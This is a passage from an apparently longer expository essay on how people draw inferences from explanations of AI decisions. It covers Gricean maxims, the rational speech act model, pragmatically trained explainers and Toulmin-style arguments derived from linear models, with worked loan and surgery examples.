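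In their experiments, published in 2022, some participants watched animated billiard balls, and others watched two office workers set off a motion detector. In one office the detector goes off only if both workers come in, and in another it goes off if either does. The boss has told one of them to stay away that morning, but both come in and the detector goes off. Participants first chose an explanation themselves. The abnormal cause was either the worker who had been told to stay away or a ball with only a 20 per cent chance of getting past a barrier. When both causes were needed, 89 per cent of participants chose the abnormal one, compared with 32 per cent when either cause was enough.

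Participants then read an explanation by someone called Ben, this time without knowing whom the boss had told to stay away. They rated from 0 to 100 how sure they were that Ben had named the abnormal cause. The average was 85 when both causes were needed and 41 when either one was enough.

A second experiment, with 143 people, turned the task round. Participants knew who should have stayed away but not which office it was, so they had to infer from Ben's explanation whether the other worker's arrival had been needed too. Here 100 meant certainty that it had. They averaged 74 if Ben had named the abnormal cause and 27 if he had named the normal one. These figures are close to what the rules of probability would recommend. When participants in this experiment chose explanations themselves, 87 per cent named the abnormal cause if both were needed and 33 per cent if either was enough. For someone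 who thinks the two kinds of office equally likely, the probability that both causes were needed, given that Ben named the abnormal one, is

0.87 / (0.87 + 0.33) = 0.725.

Harding and colleagues have since built a formal model of speakers and listeners that reproduces these inferences. So when a speaker names one cause, listeners can also learn something about the cause left out.

This creates a difficulty for a system that chooses causes differently. The loan applicant with 36 points would have succeeded with lower debts or more years in her job, so the refusal depended on both. Suppose most of the bank's applicants have debts like hers, but few have been in their jobs for as little as three years. A person explaining the refusal would probably mention the job. A system that selects the feature with the largest score will select her debts. If she knows that the bank weighs the two together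 and reads the explanation as she would a person's, she will infer that her debts are unusually high, which is false. The bank can still name her debts, but it should add that most applicants have similar ones.

The experiments favoured this kind of reasoning because they involved only two causes and two possible situations, and the explanation came from a person. How far people reason this way about software remains open. Of the 143 participants, 44 chose the abnormal cause in both offices, and what Ben said moved their judgements only about half as much as it did for people whose choice changed between offices. Participants seem to have asked themselves what they would have said in Ben's place.

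Kirfel and colleagues observe that listeners could infer just as much from an explanation if everyone's preferences about which causes to cite were reversed, because the inference depends on speaker and listener having the same preferences. An AI system could therefore choose causes by any consistent rule as long as its users knew the rule. Few users know it, and the rest will probably assume that the system chooses causes as they would.

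### Can a programmer use the maxims?

A programmer told to make a system relevant will not know where to begin. Grice himself found the questions behind his maxim of relevance exceedingly difficult. Dale and Reiter (1994), in *Computational Interpretations of the Gricean Maxims in the Generation of Referring Expressions*, took on the much narrower task of choosing a phrase that lets a listener identify the object the speaker means. Suppose there is a small black dog, a large white dog and a small black cat. A phrase picks out the small black dog if everything in it is true of that dog and, for each of the other animals, something in it is false. "The black dog" succeeds because "black" rules out the white dog and "dog" rules out the cat.

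A phrase used to identify an object should not suggest anything false. If a host asks a guest to sit by the brown wooden table, and there is only one table, the guest may wonder why its colour matters. "The newly painted table" also gives more detail than the guest needs to find it, but here the host wants her to infer that she should keep her elbows off.

A strict reading of the maxim of quantity requires the shortest phrase that identifies the intended object. Finding that phrase is NP-hard, so it can take far too long when there are many objects and properties. Dale and Reiter compared four ways of turning the maxims into a procedure and recommended the simplest, which was the fastest and, as far as they could tell, the closest to what people do.

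This is a good answer to the objection that the maxims are too vague to program, but only for tasks like theirs, where a programmer can list the objects a listener might confuse. An explanation of a decision has to rule out mistaken ideas about how the system made it, and nobody can list all of those. A programmer can still apply the test to the most likely mistakes. "On the basis of your income" fails it, because the phrase doesn't rule out the idea that the bank wants high earners. But to identify the likely mistakes, the system needs some model of what its users believe. A simple procedure without such a model is easy to write, but the Swedish employment service used one like that, and its letters repeatedly suggested false conclusions.

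### Whose purpose?

Under Grice's principle, speakers should contribute what the accepted purpose of the exchange requires, but the principle doesn't specify that purpose. Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel argue that the norms of good conversation differ between settings such as science, politics and storytelling, so the maxims alone cannot determine how a language model should talk. The speaker and listener may also disagree about the purpose. An applicant wants to know why the bank refused her, but the bank may mainly want to avoid an argument, and a vague explanation serves that purpose.

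Expectations also vary between cultures. Elinor Ochs Keenan argued in 1976 that Malagasy speakers often withhold information that a questioner wants, partly because having it brings prestige and partly because they risk losing face by committing themselves. Robert Harnish replied that Grice's maxims apply only where people are cooperating in Grice's sense. Even if this is a good defense of the theory, designers still have to find out whether their readers expect an institution such as a bank to cooperate with them.

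When much is at stake, Berman considers giving the real reasons more important than making a convincing argument, and many countries legally require public authorities to explain their decisions. These are ethical and legal grounds for choosing an explanation's purpose. The maxims help a designer pursue that purpose once she has chosen it.

### Implicature without a speaker

Grice took an implicature to be part of what a speaker means. A neural network doesn't mean anything by the probability it outputs, so one might object that it cannot implicate anything and that Grice's theory doesn't apply here.

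The objection does not apply to letters made from a template, because employees wrote the sentence and chose the words "on the basis of" when they could have chosen others. When a language model explains itself, nobody chose the words, and one can reasonably doubt whether anyone meant something by them. Readers will still draw inferences from them. In the experiment by Chromik and colleagues, participants formed rules about a model after looking at coloured cells that contained no sentences. Some of them may have generalised from the examples they saw without thinking of a speaker, so this is weak evidence that people treat software as a partner in conversation. It is better evidence that people can form false beliefs about a model without thinking of a speaker.

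Intentions matter for blame. The passer-by who knows the garage is shut is at fault because she meant the driver to believe it was open. If nobody at the bank meant Sam to believe anything about the size of his income, the bank hasn't deceived him in that sense. But it could easily have foreseen what he would think, and he is no better informed than if it had meant to deceive him.

### What the maxims are a basis for

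The maxims are most useful to designers for predicting what readers will infer, since this use doesn't require the system to cooperate or to mean anything. A designer can take a draft sentence, ask what a reader would have to assume for it to be helpful, and check whether that assumption is true of the model. For the digit-sum bank, this check takes a minute and exposes the problem. It won't catch every inference, because readers also draw on what they already believe about loans, so the designer will still have to test the sentence on some of them.

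This also changes what an honest explanation requires. The usual test of faithfulness compares the stated reason with the real one, and "on the basis of your income" passes it. It fails if truthfulness also covers what readers are entitled to infer. A bank can't be held responsible for every odd conclusion someone might reach, but it can be for those that most applicants would draw and that it could have foreseen.

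The case for imitating the form of human explanations is weaker, at least when that form is a short answer that names one cause. Between people, such an answer conveys a lot because the listener knows roughly how the speaker chose the cause. A system that gives equally short answers but chooses causes differently will imply things that aren't true. It should either choose as people do or add a few words to correct what its choice would otherwise suggest. The bank in the loan example could write: "You need 50 points and have 36. Your debts lowered your score by 20 points, which is typical of our applicants. Your three years in your job added 6 points, which is fewer than most applicants get."

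## Choosing an explanation by modelling the listener

If a bank had a formula that predicted what applicants would conclude from a letter, a program could compare many possible sentences and choose the one that would give applicants the most accurate beliefs. Cognitive scientists have such a formula for simple conversations, and some computer scientists have tried to apply it to explanations of AI decisions.

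### The rational speech act model

Michael Frank and Noah Goodman proposed the rational speech act model in 2012, which uses probabilities to express the kind of inference that Grice described. *Aligning Explanations with Human Communication* (Teneggi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the model with Bob, who wants to tell Alice which of three friends he is thinking of. One friend has glasses and a hat, one has only glasses, and one has neither. If Bob says "my friend with glasses", Alice will pick the friend with only glasses, because Bob would have mentioned the hat if he had meant the friend with both.

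The model has three agents. The literal listener believes what he hears and infers nothing further. The speaker chooses her words based on what the literal listener would conclude from them. The pragmatic listener reasons about why the speaker chose those words.

L₀(w | u) ∝ T(u, w) · P(w)

S(u | w) ∝ exp(α · [ln L₀(w | u) − C(u)])

L₁(w | u) ∝ S(u | w) · P(w)

Here w is one way things might be, such as a possible reason for a refusal, and u is something the speaker might say. P(w) is how probable the listener thought w was beforehand. T(u, w) is 1 if u is true when w is the case, and 0 otherwise. L₀(w | u) is the probability that the literal listener gives to w after hearing u, and L₁(w | u) is the pragmatic listener's. S(u | w) is the probability that a speaker who knows w will say u. C(u) is the cost of saying u, which is usually higher for longer statements. The rationality parameter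 α sets how strongly the speaker favours the best statement. If α is close to 0, she chooses among the true statements almost at random, and if it is very high, she nearly always picks the best one. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the right-hand side is calculated for every option and divided by the total to make the probabilities add up to 1. The functions exp and ln undo each other, so when α is 1 and C(u) is always 0, the speaker chooses each statement in proportion to L₀(w | u).

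Scontras, Tessler and Franke (2021) write in *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* that the model consistently predicts human behaviour correctly. Researchers first developed the model for games like Bob's. In *Colors in Context* (2017), for example, one player describes one of three colour swatches so that another can pick it out. Both players can see every possibility, which is rarely true of a bank and its applicants.

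### A true sentence that misleads

Suppose a bank refuses anyone whose income is too low or whose debts are too high. An applicant knows that her income is too low and thinks her debts are equally likely to be acceptable or too high. For her, there is therefore a probability of 1/2 that the bank refused her for income alone and 1/2 that it refused her for both income and debt. The bank can tell her "income counted against you", "debt counted against you" or "both did".

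The first statement is true either way, so a literal listener who hears it still gives each reason a probability of 1/2. The other two are true only if debt counted, so either of them would make him certain that the reason was income and debt. If the reason was income alone, the speaker can truthfully say only "income", and she says it with probability 1. If the reason was income and debt, all three statements are true, and after hearing them the literal listener would give the actual reason probabilities of 1/2, 1 and 1. Dividing by their total of 2.5, the speaker says "income" with probability 1/5 and each of the others with probability 2/5. A pragmatic applicant who hears only "income" should then calculate:

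L₁(income alone | "income") = (1 × 1/2) / (1 × 1/2 + 1/5 × 1/2) = 5/6.

But if the bank's software only names the factor with the largest score, and income has the largest score in both cases, it will name income whether or not the applicant's debts mattered. The probability that they didn't matter is therefore still 1/2, yet a true sentence has made her 83 per cent sure of it. If 100 applicants got this letter, they would expect debt to have counted for about 17 of them, but it would have counted for about 50.

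A literal listener would have correctly kept the probability at 1/2. The applicant is wrong because she assumes the software chose its words for her. If she thought it chose them even more carefully, with α at 2, she would be 90 per cent sure.

### Explainers built for literal readers

Feng and Tan (2022), in *Pragmatic AI Explanations*, argue that AI explanations in general have this mismatch. They call a speaker level 0 if she addresses a literal listener and level 1 if she addresses a pragmatic one. Pragmatic listeners infer the speaker's intentions, including whether she is explaining or trying to persuade them. They argue that existing explanation methods loosely resemble level-0 speakers and don't account for these inferences.

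The software that names the top factor does not reach even level 0. When debt counted, a level-0 speaker would mention it four times out of five. A level-1 speaker would also foresee that an applicant told only "income" would give the actual reason a probability of just 1/6, and would say only "income" one time in 13, compared with the level-0 speaker's one in five. These levels describe how a speaker chooses an explanation, so a simple method can still produce a good one by luck. For example, the top-factor software writes exactly the right letter to an applicant whom the bank refused for income alone.

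Feng and Tan propose two ways to collect data for building level-1 explainers. The first is to learn from listeners' reactions. LIME's scores often appear as a heatmap, with one colour for words that supported a prediction and another for words that counted against it. The designer assumes that readers can tell the colours apart and know what they mean, which may be false for someone who is colour-blind or grew up with other colour associations. An experimenter could show half the users blue and red and the other half green and red, record how they respond, and learn which scheme suits which user.

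The second proposal concerns explanations that people write as training data. For the e-SNLI dataset, annotators marked the words that mattered most to a classification and explained the classification in writing. They wrote as if their readers knew a person was explaining, but a system trained on their work will address readers who know it is software. Feng and Tan therefore suggest that annotators play the AI in an interface and write as if their reader believed an AI was speaking.

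This is worth doing only if people interpret messages from software differently from messages from other people. *Must AI Spell It Out?* (Das, Demberg and Feit, 2026) cites evidence that they do. In an earlier experiment, people interpreted an ambiguous message less pragmatically when told that it came from ChatGPT rather than from an adult, even though they rated ChatGPT's abilities highly.

Their own experiment suggests that people can work out what a machine leaves out. The 114 participants watched a grid of 24 changing numbers from four delivery drones and clicked on any number that became critical. A briefing before each scene covered either most or few of the coming problems. One group heard a voice assistant that announced problems in full and in the order they arose, as in "drone 3, battery low". The other group heard an assistant based on the rational speech act model, which shortened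 this to "battery low" if the briefing had led the listener to expect trouble with drone 3. It used the time saved to announce other problems. Participants understood the shortened alerts almost as reliably as the full ones, and they spotted more problems with this assistant. The advantage was greatest in scenes where the briefing had covered few problems, although simulations with artificial listeners had predicted that people who already knew most would gain most.

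The assistant could rely on its model of the listener because the researchers had written the briefings, but a bank doesn't know what its applicants have read about credit. The alerts also reported facts about drones, which is easier than explaining how a system reached a decision.

### Training a speaker and a listener together

Teneggi and colleagues wanted to adapt explanations to listeners without first having to describe what those listeners believe. Their method starts with a fixed classifier, a model that assigns a label to a picture. A neural network, the speaker, receives the classifier's internal representation of the picture and produces a short list of claims, such as "yellow belly: yes". Another network, the listener, reads the claims without seeing the picture and guesses which label the classifier chose. The speaker learns to produce lists that score highly on

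fidelity(u, x) + λ · ln L(y | u),

where x is the picture, u is the list of claims, y is the classifier's label and L(y | u) is the probability that the listener gives to that label. Fidelity measures how much of the list is true of the picture. In the main experiments, each feature that the list correctly affirms counts 1 and each feature that it correctly denies counts 0.4, divided by the length of the list. Six claims with four correct affirmations, one correct denial and one mistake would therefore score 4.4/6, or about 0.73. The weight λ determines how much the listener matters. The researchers set it to 0.2 for what they call the pragmatic speaker and to 0 for the literal speaker, which ignores the listener.

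Training alternates between the two networks. For each picture, the speaker produces four lists, which the program ranks by score and groups into all six possible pairs. The program then adjusts the speaker using direct preference optimisation, a method for fitting language models to human preferences. This makes the better list in each pair more likely and the worse one less likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the speaker's previous version. Next, the program trains the listener on new lists from the speaker, and the cycle repeats. Preference optimisation requires only a judgement of which of two explanations is better, so people could provide the rankings without anyone having to model their beliefs. In these experiments, however, software did the ranking.

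The researchers compared the two speakers with V-IP, an earlier method that builds a list by repeatedly adding the claim most informative about the label. The table gives the percentage of labels that the software listener guessed correctly.

| Task | Possible labels | Claims per list | Literal speaker | V-IP | Pragmatic speaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 200 | 6 | 13 | 26 | 53 |
| Everyday objects | 300 | 12 | 34 | 51 | 67 |
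| Chest X-rays | 2 | 4 | 85 | not tested | 99 |

V-IP overtook the pragmatic speaker when the lists were much longer, so the speaker's advantage is mainly in choosing well when space is short. The speaker also learned to suit simulated listeners with different preferences, such as a doctor who prefers clinical terms and a patient who prefers everyday words, without reducing the listeners' accuracy. Teneggi, Wang and colleagues (2025) later presented a shorter version of the method, tested on lung X-rays, in *Adaptive Explanations via Direct Preference Optimization*.

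### Forty people and five birds

Software listeners may not resemble human ones, so Teneggi and colleagues also tested 40 people. Participants learned to recognise five species from two photographs of each, then had to identify birds from lists of claims alone. Overall, they did better with the pragmatic speakers, especially one adapted to a listener who prefers claims about a bird's head, colours and patterns.

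Participants identified the American goldfinch, a yellow bird with black wings, from 6 per cent of the literal speaker's lists, 52 per cent of the ordinary pragmatic speaker's and 79 per cent of the adapted speaker's. Guessing among the five species would have been right 20 per cent of the time. The literal speaker's claims were correct, but they described features such as the bird's short bill and solid breast and never mentioned yellow. Participants may have done worse than guessing with these lists because they expected anyone describing a yellow bird to mention its colour, and so ruled the goldfinch out.

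The software listener recognised every goldfinch from the ordinary pragmatic speaker's lists, but people did so only half the time. Those lists mentioned a yellow belly, which Wilson's warbler, another of the five species, also has. The adapted speaker did worst of the three speakers on Wilson's warbler, with 36 per cent. Each combination of speaker and species had only about 32 answers, and the researchers had picked species on which their software listeners did well. The results are encouraging about people's ability to use such lists, but suggest that software is a poor substitute for human listeners.

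A larger problem with the lists is that fidelity measures only whether a claim is true of the bird, not whether the classifier used it. A bank that secretly adds up digits could use the same method to tell an applicant that she rents her flat and changed jobs last year. Both claims might be true and might help a reader guess that the bank refused her, even though neither played any part in the refusal. Teneggi and colleagues acknowledge this distinction and suggest that future versions could count only concepts that make a statistical difference to the classifier's predictions.

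Some evidence suggests that the lists reflect the classifier. The pragmatic listener tended to do well on the species that the classifier labelled accurately, and this link was much weaker for the literal listener. But the link may exist because some birds are easy to recognise from either a photograph or a description. The lists for different pictures of one species also became very similar, and the features listed as absent hardly varied. If every goldfinch gets nearly the same list, the list may show which label the classifier chose but not why it chose that label for a particular picture.

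A refused applicant also knows the decision already. If the bank's software were rewarded for helping her guess it, "we refused your application" would get a perfect score. The researchers avoided this problem with X-rays by leaving "lung opacity", the finding the classifier had to detect, out of the list of possible claims.

### What the listener will do with it

Harding and colleagues judge an explanation by how much it helps the listener with a choice. In their communication-first account, the listener has a set of possible actions, and the reward for each depends on how things really are. The goodness of an explanation is the reward the listener can expect after hearing it minus the reward they could have expected without it.

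In their example, a thatched house burns down during a drought, and the fire needed both the thatch and the drought. A neighbour asks why it happened. He doesn't know whether thatch or drought causes fires, so the answers "because the roof was thatched" and "because there was a drought" would rule out equally many possibilities. But he is considering replacing his own thatched roof, and only the first answer helps him decide.

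Often the speaker doesn't know what the listener wants to do. For such cases, Harding and colleagues imagine the listener playing a game in which he must pick one thing to change, across all the situations that might arise, to change the outcome. Suppose 10 per cent of houses have thatched roofs and droughts occur 60 per cent of the time. If a fire needs both thatch and drought, changing the roof makes a difference whenever there is a drought (60 per cent), while changing the weather makes a difference only when the roof is thatched (10 per cent). A helpful speaker will therefore mention the thatch. If either were enough to cause a fire, changing the roof would matter only when there was no drought (40 per cent) and changing the weather only when there was no thatch (90 per cent), so she should mention the drought. This gives a reason for the pattern Kirfel and colleagues found in which causes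 people choose.

An explanation's goodness can also be negative. Suppose the refused applicant will apply again once her income is high enough, and has to decide whether to pay off her debts first. The right choice is worth 1 to her, paying off debts needlessly −1, and a second refusal −3. With even odds that debt counted against her, paying has an expected value of 0 and not paying −1, so without an explanation she pays. The top-factor letter, which mentions only income, makes her 5/6 sure that debt didn't count. Not paying now has an expected value of 1/3 and paying −2/3, so she doesn't pay. If debt did count, she gets −3 instead of 1, so the letter's goodness is −4. If it didn't, she gets 1 instead of −1, so the letter's goodness is 2. The two cases are equally likely, so the letter's average goodness is −1, and applicants would be better off if the bank told them nothing.

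### Whose beliefs?

P(w) in the formulas is what the listener believes before the explanation, but in practice the system has to use somebody's estimate of it. Feng and Tan consider this the main weakness of their approach. The model assumes that speaker and listener share a picture of the world, and nobody can be sure how far people and AI systems do. Fried, Tomlin and colleagues (2022), in *Pragmatics in Language Grounding*, note that two people who see different parts of a scene can wrongly believe they have agreed. A system could learn something about its listener from follow-up questions, but a system that explains its decision in a letter has to guess.

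An obvious rule is to tell people what they don't already know. *Finding Uncommon Ground* (2025) proposes comparing the system's beliefs with what it knows of the user's and explaining the differences. If an explanation contained only things the user already believed, he would wonder why the system had reached a different conclusion from the same facts. The rule is sensible, but Harding and colleagues describe an exception. Bob is late to meet Charlie, whose birthday he forgot last week, and asks Alice why Charlie is cross. If she answers "because you were late", she names a cause Bob already knew, but he can rightly infer that Charlie isn't cross about the birthday, because Alice would have mentioned it if it had mattered. The loan applicant made the same kind of inference from the letter about income.

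The listener may also be wrong about the system. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) argues that a robot needs to represent that its user can hold a false belief, for instance when the two disagree about the state of the world. With an AI decision, the false belief may be about the model that made it. Sam, who got his loan from the bank that adds up digits, never considered that a bank might do this, so for him the real rule has a prior probability of 0. The pragmatic listener's formula multiplies by that prior, so the result stays 0 whatever the bank hints. The formulas describe how people choose among possibilities they have already thought of, with no step for adding a new one, so the bank has to state the rule outright for Sam to consider it.

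People also differ in how far they take this kind of reasoning. Harding and colleagues conjecture that a typical listener reasons only about a speaker who is reasoning about a literal listener. *A Cognitively Grounded Bayesian Framework for Misinformation Susceptibility* (2026) models listeners who reason less deeply or start from distorted beliefs, and predicts that some kinds of claim will mislead them more easily. If some readers are literal and others pragmatic, a sentence chosen for one group may fail the other. The bank can avoid this by leaving less to infer. "Your income counted against you, but your debts did not" and "both your income and your debts counted against you" each mean the same thing to literal and pragmatic readers, and they are only a few words longer.

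### When the listener's response becomes the goal

A method that rewards a speaker for what listeners come to believe or do will make her more persuasive. In the rational speech act model this is harmless, because she is only trying to persuade the listener of w, the actual reason. She never makes a false statement, since a literal listener who believed it would give w a probability of 0, and her reward, the logarithm of that probability, would be minus infinity. Among true statements, she prefers those that raise the listener's belief in w.

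Teneggi and colleagues relax both conditions. Their speaker tries to make the listener believe in the classifier's label rather than in its reasons. Truth is also only one term in a sum, so a large enough gain in persuasiveness can outweigh a false claim. Suppose one list has a fidelity of 1 and makes the listener 50 per cent sure of the label, while another has a fidelity of 0.5 and makes the listener 95 per cent sure. With λ at 0.2, the first list scores about 0.86 and the second 0.49. With λ at 1, the first scores about 0.31 and the second 0.45. The researchers report some sign of this trade-off even at the low λ they used. The literal and pragmatic speakers made about equally accurate claims about birds, but the literal speaker's claims about the X-rays were more accurate.

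The danger would probably grow if people supplied the preferences. They usually can't tell which of two explanations is faithful, so they will tend to choose the more plausible one, and training on those choices will make the speaker more plausible. In Buçinca and colleagues' exercise experiment, how competent people felt was unrelated to how much they had learned. Feng and Tan's proposal to learn from listeners' reactions can carry the same risk, depending on which reactions one records. It is safe to check whether users read the colours on a heatmap correctly, but not to ask whether they liked the explanation.

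An explanation can also be useful without being true. Harding and colleagues' measure depends on what the listener does, so a false reason that leads him to the right action can score as well as a true one. In their account, a "because" statement is true only if it names an actual cause. They assume that the speaker knows everything relevant and wants only to help the listener, though they mention that later work could drop both assumptions. A bank might prefer applicants not to appeal, and if its software used the bank's reward instead of the applicant's, the same calculation would select the sentence that best discouraged appeals. Even well-meaning people have more than one aim when they explain. *Empathy in Explanation* (2025) models both tactful and candid explainers, and in one of its experiments the model's predictions fitted people's responses less closely for tactful explainers (r²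 = 0.76) than for candid ones (r² = 0.90).

Feng and Tan also consider deceiving listeners into believing that a person wrote the explanations. A system trained on human explanations would then match what its listeners expect. They call this solution naive and warn that the consequences could be catastrophic once listeners found out. They think it would be safer and more honest to give the system information about how people perceive it and have it explain accordingly.

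One safeguard against this is to discard false explanations before comparing the rest, so that persuasiveness cannot make up for a falsehood. An explanation must accurately describe how the decision was made, not just state a true fact about the applicant. But the letter that mentioned only income would pass this test, so the reward has to change too. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) describes a suitable aim, an AI that models its user to help the user build an accurate model of the AI. A bank could measure this by simulatability, rewarding the speaker only when people correctly predict its decisions about other applicants.

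The bank can check these predictions by running its model on those applicants, even if the model is opaque. Discarding false explanations is harder because it requires knowing why the model made its decision. With the points formula, anyone can look this up. With a neural network, the bank would have to rely on estimates such as LIME's, and a speaker trained to convince people would make a wrong estimate as convincing as a right one.

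## Reasons given as arguments with unstated premises

Suppose a bank that uses the points formula writes to a refused applicant and tells her only that her debts are relatively high. She will probably infer that the bank lowers everyone's score for debt, and that she would have scored higher with less debt. Neither statement is in the letter, but both are true of the formula. Berman has worked out when the rule that readers infer from such a short reason is certain to be true of the model, so that a designer can rely on the short reason.

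### Claim, datum and warrant

In the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's model of argument, the claim is what the speaker wants the listener to accept, the datum is a particular fact that supports the claim, and the warrant is the general rule that links the two. *From Interpretability to Clinically Relevant Linguistic Explanations* (Berman, Gregoromichelaki and Parai, 2025) gives the example of telling someone that he has a cold (claim) because his nose is running (datum). The unstated warrant is that a runny nose is a symptom of a cold. Datum and warrant resemble the circumstance and the law in Hempel and Oppenheim's model of explanation, except that a warrant can have exceptions. If the listener doubts the warrant, the speaker can defend it with further evidence, which Toulmin called backing.

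The claim corresponds roughly to a model's prediction, the data to the facts about this person, and the warrants to the statistical patterns the model learned in training.

People often leave the warrant out of an argument. An argument with an unstated premise is called an enthymeme, a term from Aristotle's rhetoric. In a standard example, two colleagues are walking to work and one says, "Let's walk along Walnut Street. It's shorter." Berman, Breitholtz and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining predictions with enthymematic counterfactuals*, find two unstated rules in this remark, that a shorter route is faster and that people who are going somewhere want to get there as fast as possible. The second colleague can agree that Walnut Street is shorter and still reject either rule, because the shortest route isn't always the fastest and he might prefer the scenic one on a sunny day.

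The same paper imagines a loan system whose users can reject its unstated rules. The system tells a refused applicant that he would have got the loan with a better job and an income above €2,500. He answers that he can't easily get a better job, so it suggests a higher income alone, which is also out of reach. The system has so far left out age, on the rule that nobody can become younger, but with nothing else to suggest, it says it would have accepted him if he were five years younger. This pleases him because his partner might qualify. The dialogue only sketches what such a system could do, but it shows how a sensible unstated rule can hide something the listener wants to know.

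### How listeners supply the missing rule

Many rules could connect the length of Walnut Street to the suggestion, including one that favours streets of exactly 640 metres, but nobody would think of that one. Breitholtz, in *Enthymemes and Topoi in Dialogue* (2020), holds that listeners look for the missing rule among the things they already believe. The rule must fit the argument, come to mind easily and combine well with their other beliefs. She calls such a rule a topos (plural topoi), Aristotle's word for roughly what Toulmin meant by a warrant.

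The linguist Oswald Ducrot argued in 1988 that topoi tend to be gradual, meaning that they link two scales, as in "the shorter the route, the better." Such a rule applies more strongly in extreme cases, so saving twenty minutes is a much better reason to choose a route than saving twenty seconds. Mathematicians call a relationship monotonic if, as one quantity rises, the other either never falls or never rises.

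Several observations suggest that listeners will supply rules of this form. Comparative words like "shorter" imply a scale, and the doctors in the consultations Berman analysed often used such words without stating the rule. He also cites psychological studies in which people found monotonic relationships easier to process than more complicated ones. Some of the lenders in the experiment by Chromik and colleagues also assumed that relationships were monotonic.

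Still, this is only a default. Ducrot granted that speakers can use a rule and its opposite at the same time. For example, someone who wants exercise may object that the way along Chestnut Street is "too short", even though she generally prefers short routes.

Listeners fill in the unstated rule from their own beliefs, not by inspecting the model. A short reason therefore informs them only if the model follows the kind of rule they expect, so wording a good explanation depends partly on the choice of model.

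### Drawing arguments from a linear model

Berman's method applies to generalised linear models, which are common in medicine. Such a model multiplies each input by a fixed number, adds up the results and converts the total into a prediction:

E[Y | X] = g⁻¹(β₀ + β₁X₁ + β₂X₂ + …)

Here E[Y | X] is the expected outcome, such as the probability that a patient will be satisfied with an operation. X₁, X₂ and so on are numerical facts about the patient. The coefficients β₁, β₂ and so on come from training, and β₀ is a constant. The link function g converts the expected outcome into the total, and its inverse g⁻¹ converts the total back into the expected outcome. In logistic regression, a common model of this type, the total is the natural logarithm of the odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability. A total of 0 then means a probability of 50 per cent, and a higher total means a higher probability.

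The bank's points formula has the same structure without the final conversion.

To explain a prediction, the method compares the patient with a reference case R, such as an average patient. This requires only a rearrangement of the total:

β₀ + Σ βᵢRᵢ + Σ βᵢ(Xᵢ − Rᵢ)

The first two terms are the total for the reference patient. Each βᵢ(Xᵢ − Rᵢ) is one feature's contribution, its coefficient times the patient's difference from the reference. The rearrangement adds and subtracts βᵢRᵢ, so the prediction stays the same.

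A fact counts for the outcome if its contribution is positive and against it if the contribution is negative. The system describes a numerical value as relatively high if it is above the reference and relatively low if it is below. For a yes-or-no feature, it states the fact, as in "has other illnesses". If a patient scores 0 for back pain, the system writes "no back pain", because "relatively mild back pain" would suggest that she has some.

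The warrant comes from the sign of the coefficient. If the coefficient for back pain is negative, the warrant is that the model associates milder back pain with a higher probability of success. The system can also report how much the feature could change the probability, calculated from the size of the coefficient and the steepest slope of g⁻¹, which is 1/4 in logistic regression. With a coefficient of −0.3, one more point of pain can therefore lower the probability by at most 0.3 × 1/4 = 0.075, or 7.5 percentage points.

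### One patient, two comparisons

Berman considers a patient whose back pain is 4 on a scale from 0 to 10. He gives no coefficient, but suppose it is −0.3 per point. The average patient has a score of about 6, so the contribution of back pain is

−0.3 × (4 − 6) = +0.6.

The patient's "relatively mild back pain" speaks for success. But the reference could also be a patient in ideal circumstances for surgery, with a score of 1. The contribution is then

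−0.3 × (4 − 1) = −0.9,

and the same patient's "relatively severe back pain" speaks against success.

These two statements describe the same prediction, although they sound contradictory. Suppose the average patient has a 61 per cent chance of success, which corresponds to a total of about 0.45. Adding 0.6 gives 1.05, or about 74 per cent. If the ideal patient differs from the average one only in back pain, her total is 0.45 + 1.5 = 1.95, or about 88 per cent. Subtracting 0.9 from that also gives 1.05, or about 74 per cent.

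The reference works like a foil. One explanation addresses why the patient's chance is 74 per cent rather than the average patient's 61, and the other why it is not the ideal patient's 88. She therefore needs to know which comparison the system is making. If she hears that her pain is relatively severe and assumes the comparison is with other people who have had the operation, she will wrongly conclude that most of them were in less pain.

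### Why the inferred rule is true

A doctor who reads that a patient's relatively mild back pain speaks for success will infer that the patient has less pain than the reference patient (X < R). The doctor will also infer a general rule, that the model predicts a better chance of success the milder a patient's pain is. The first inference is true because the system uses the word "mild" only when X < R. The proof that the general rule is also true takes three steps.

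1. The system presents back pain as speaking for success only if β(X − R) > 0.
2. The patient's pain is below the reference, so X − R < 0.
3. A product of two numbers is positive only if both have the same sign, so β < 0.

A negative coefficient means that each additional point of pain lowers the prediction, which is the rule the doctor inferred. In the other comparison, where relatively severe pain counts against success, X − R is positive and the product is negative, so β is again negative. Both descriptions of the patient with a score of 4 lead to the same true rule.

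The inference also works in reverse. If the system gives only the warrant in support of a good prediction, the doctor will infer that this patient has relatively mild pain. She is right, because β is negative and the contribution is positive, so X must be below R.

This assumes that the features don't interact, so the contribution of pain can't depend on the patient's age or anything else. Otherwise a rule that held for one patient might fail for the next. It also assumes that each feature's effect has a constant direction, which multiplying the feature by a fixed coefficient guarantees. Adding the square of the pain score as another input could remove that guarantee.

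The last assumption is that the listener expects the direction of the effect to stay the same. Berman shows that a weaker expectation is enough. A doctor might suspect that the rule breaks down for patients with hardly any pain, since they have little for surgery to improve. She then allows for an exception that isn't in the model, but she believes nothing false about the model.

The guarantee is unusual in this field, where researchers mostly have to test what readers infer from an explanation. But it covers only the direction of an effect, not its size, and it doesn't cover what readers infer when an explanation omits a factor. The applicant born abroad would infer a true rule about debts and still be wrong about whether his birthplace mattered. To prevent this, the system has to mention the other factors or at least make clear that others exist.

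### The same words from a random forest

A designer could attach the same sentence to a random forest. If LIME or SHAP attributes a good prediction partly to back pain, and the patient's pain is below average, the system reports "relatively mild back pain". The doctor will infer the same rule, but in this case it may be false.

Suppose a forest gives a 70 per cent chance of success to patients with a pain score between 3 and 5, and 50 per cent to everyone else. A patient with a score of 4 gets 70 per cent. SHAP will correctly attribute this to her back pain, which is milder than the average of 6. But a doctor who reads the explanation will expect a patient with a score of 2 to do at least as well, and the forest gives that patient 50 per cent. The explanation is true but suggests a false rule, as with the bank that added up digits, although here nobody was hiding anything.

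Interactions cause the same problem. A forest might count mild pain in a patient's favor under the age of 60 and against the patient at older ages. The explanation for a 45-year-old would then mislead a doctor about a 70-year-old. In the proof, a single coefficient determines the contribution for every patient, so the contribution has the same sign for all of them. A LIME or SHAP score describes one prediction, and the score for the next patient may have the opposite sign.

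### Getting arguments out of opaque models

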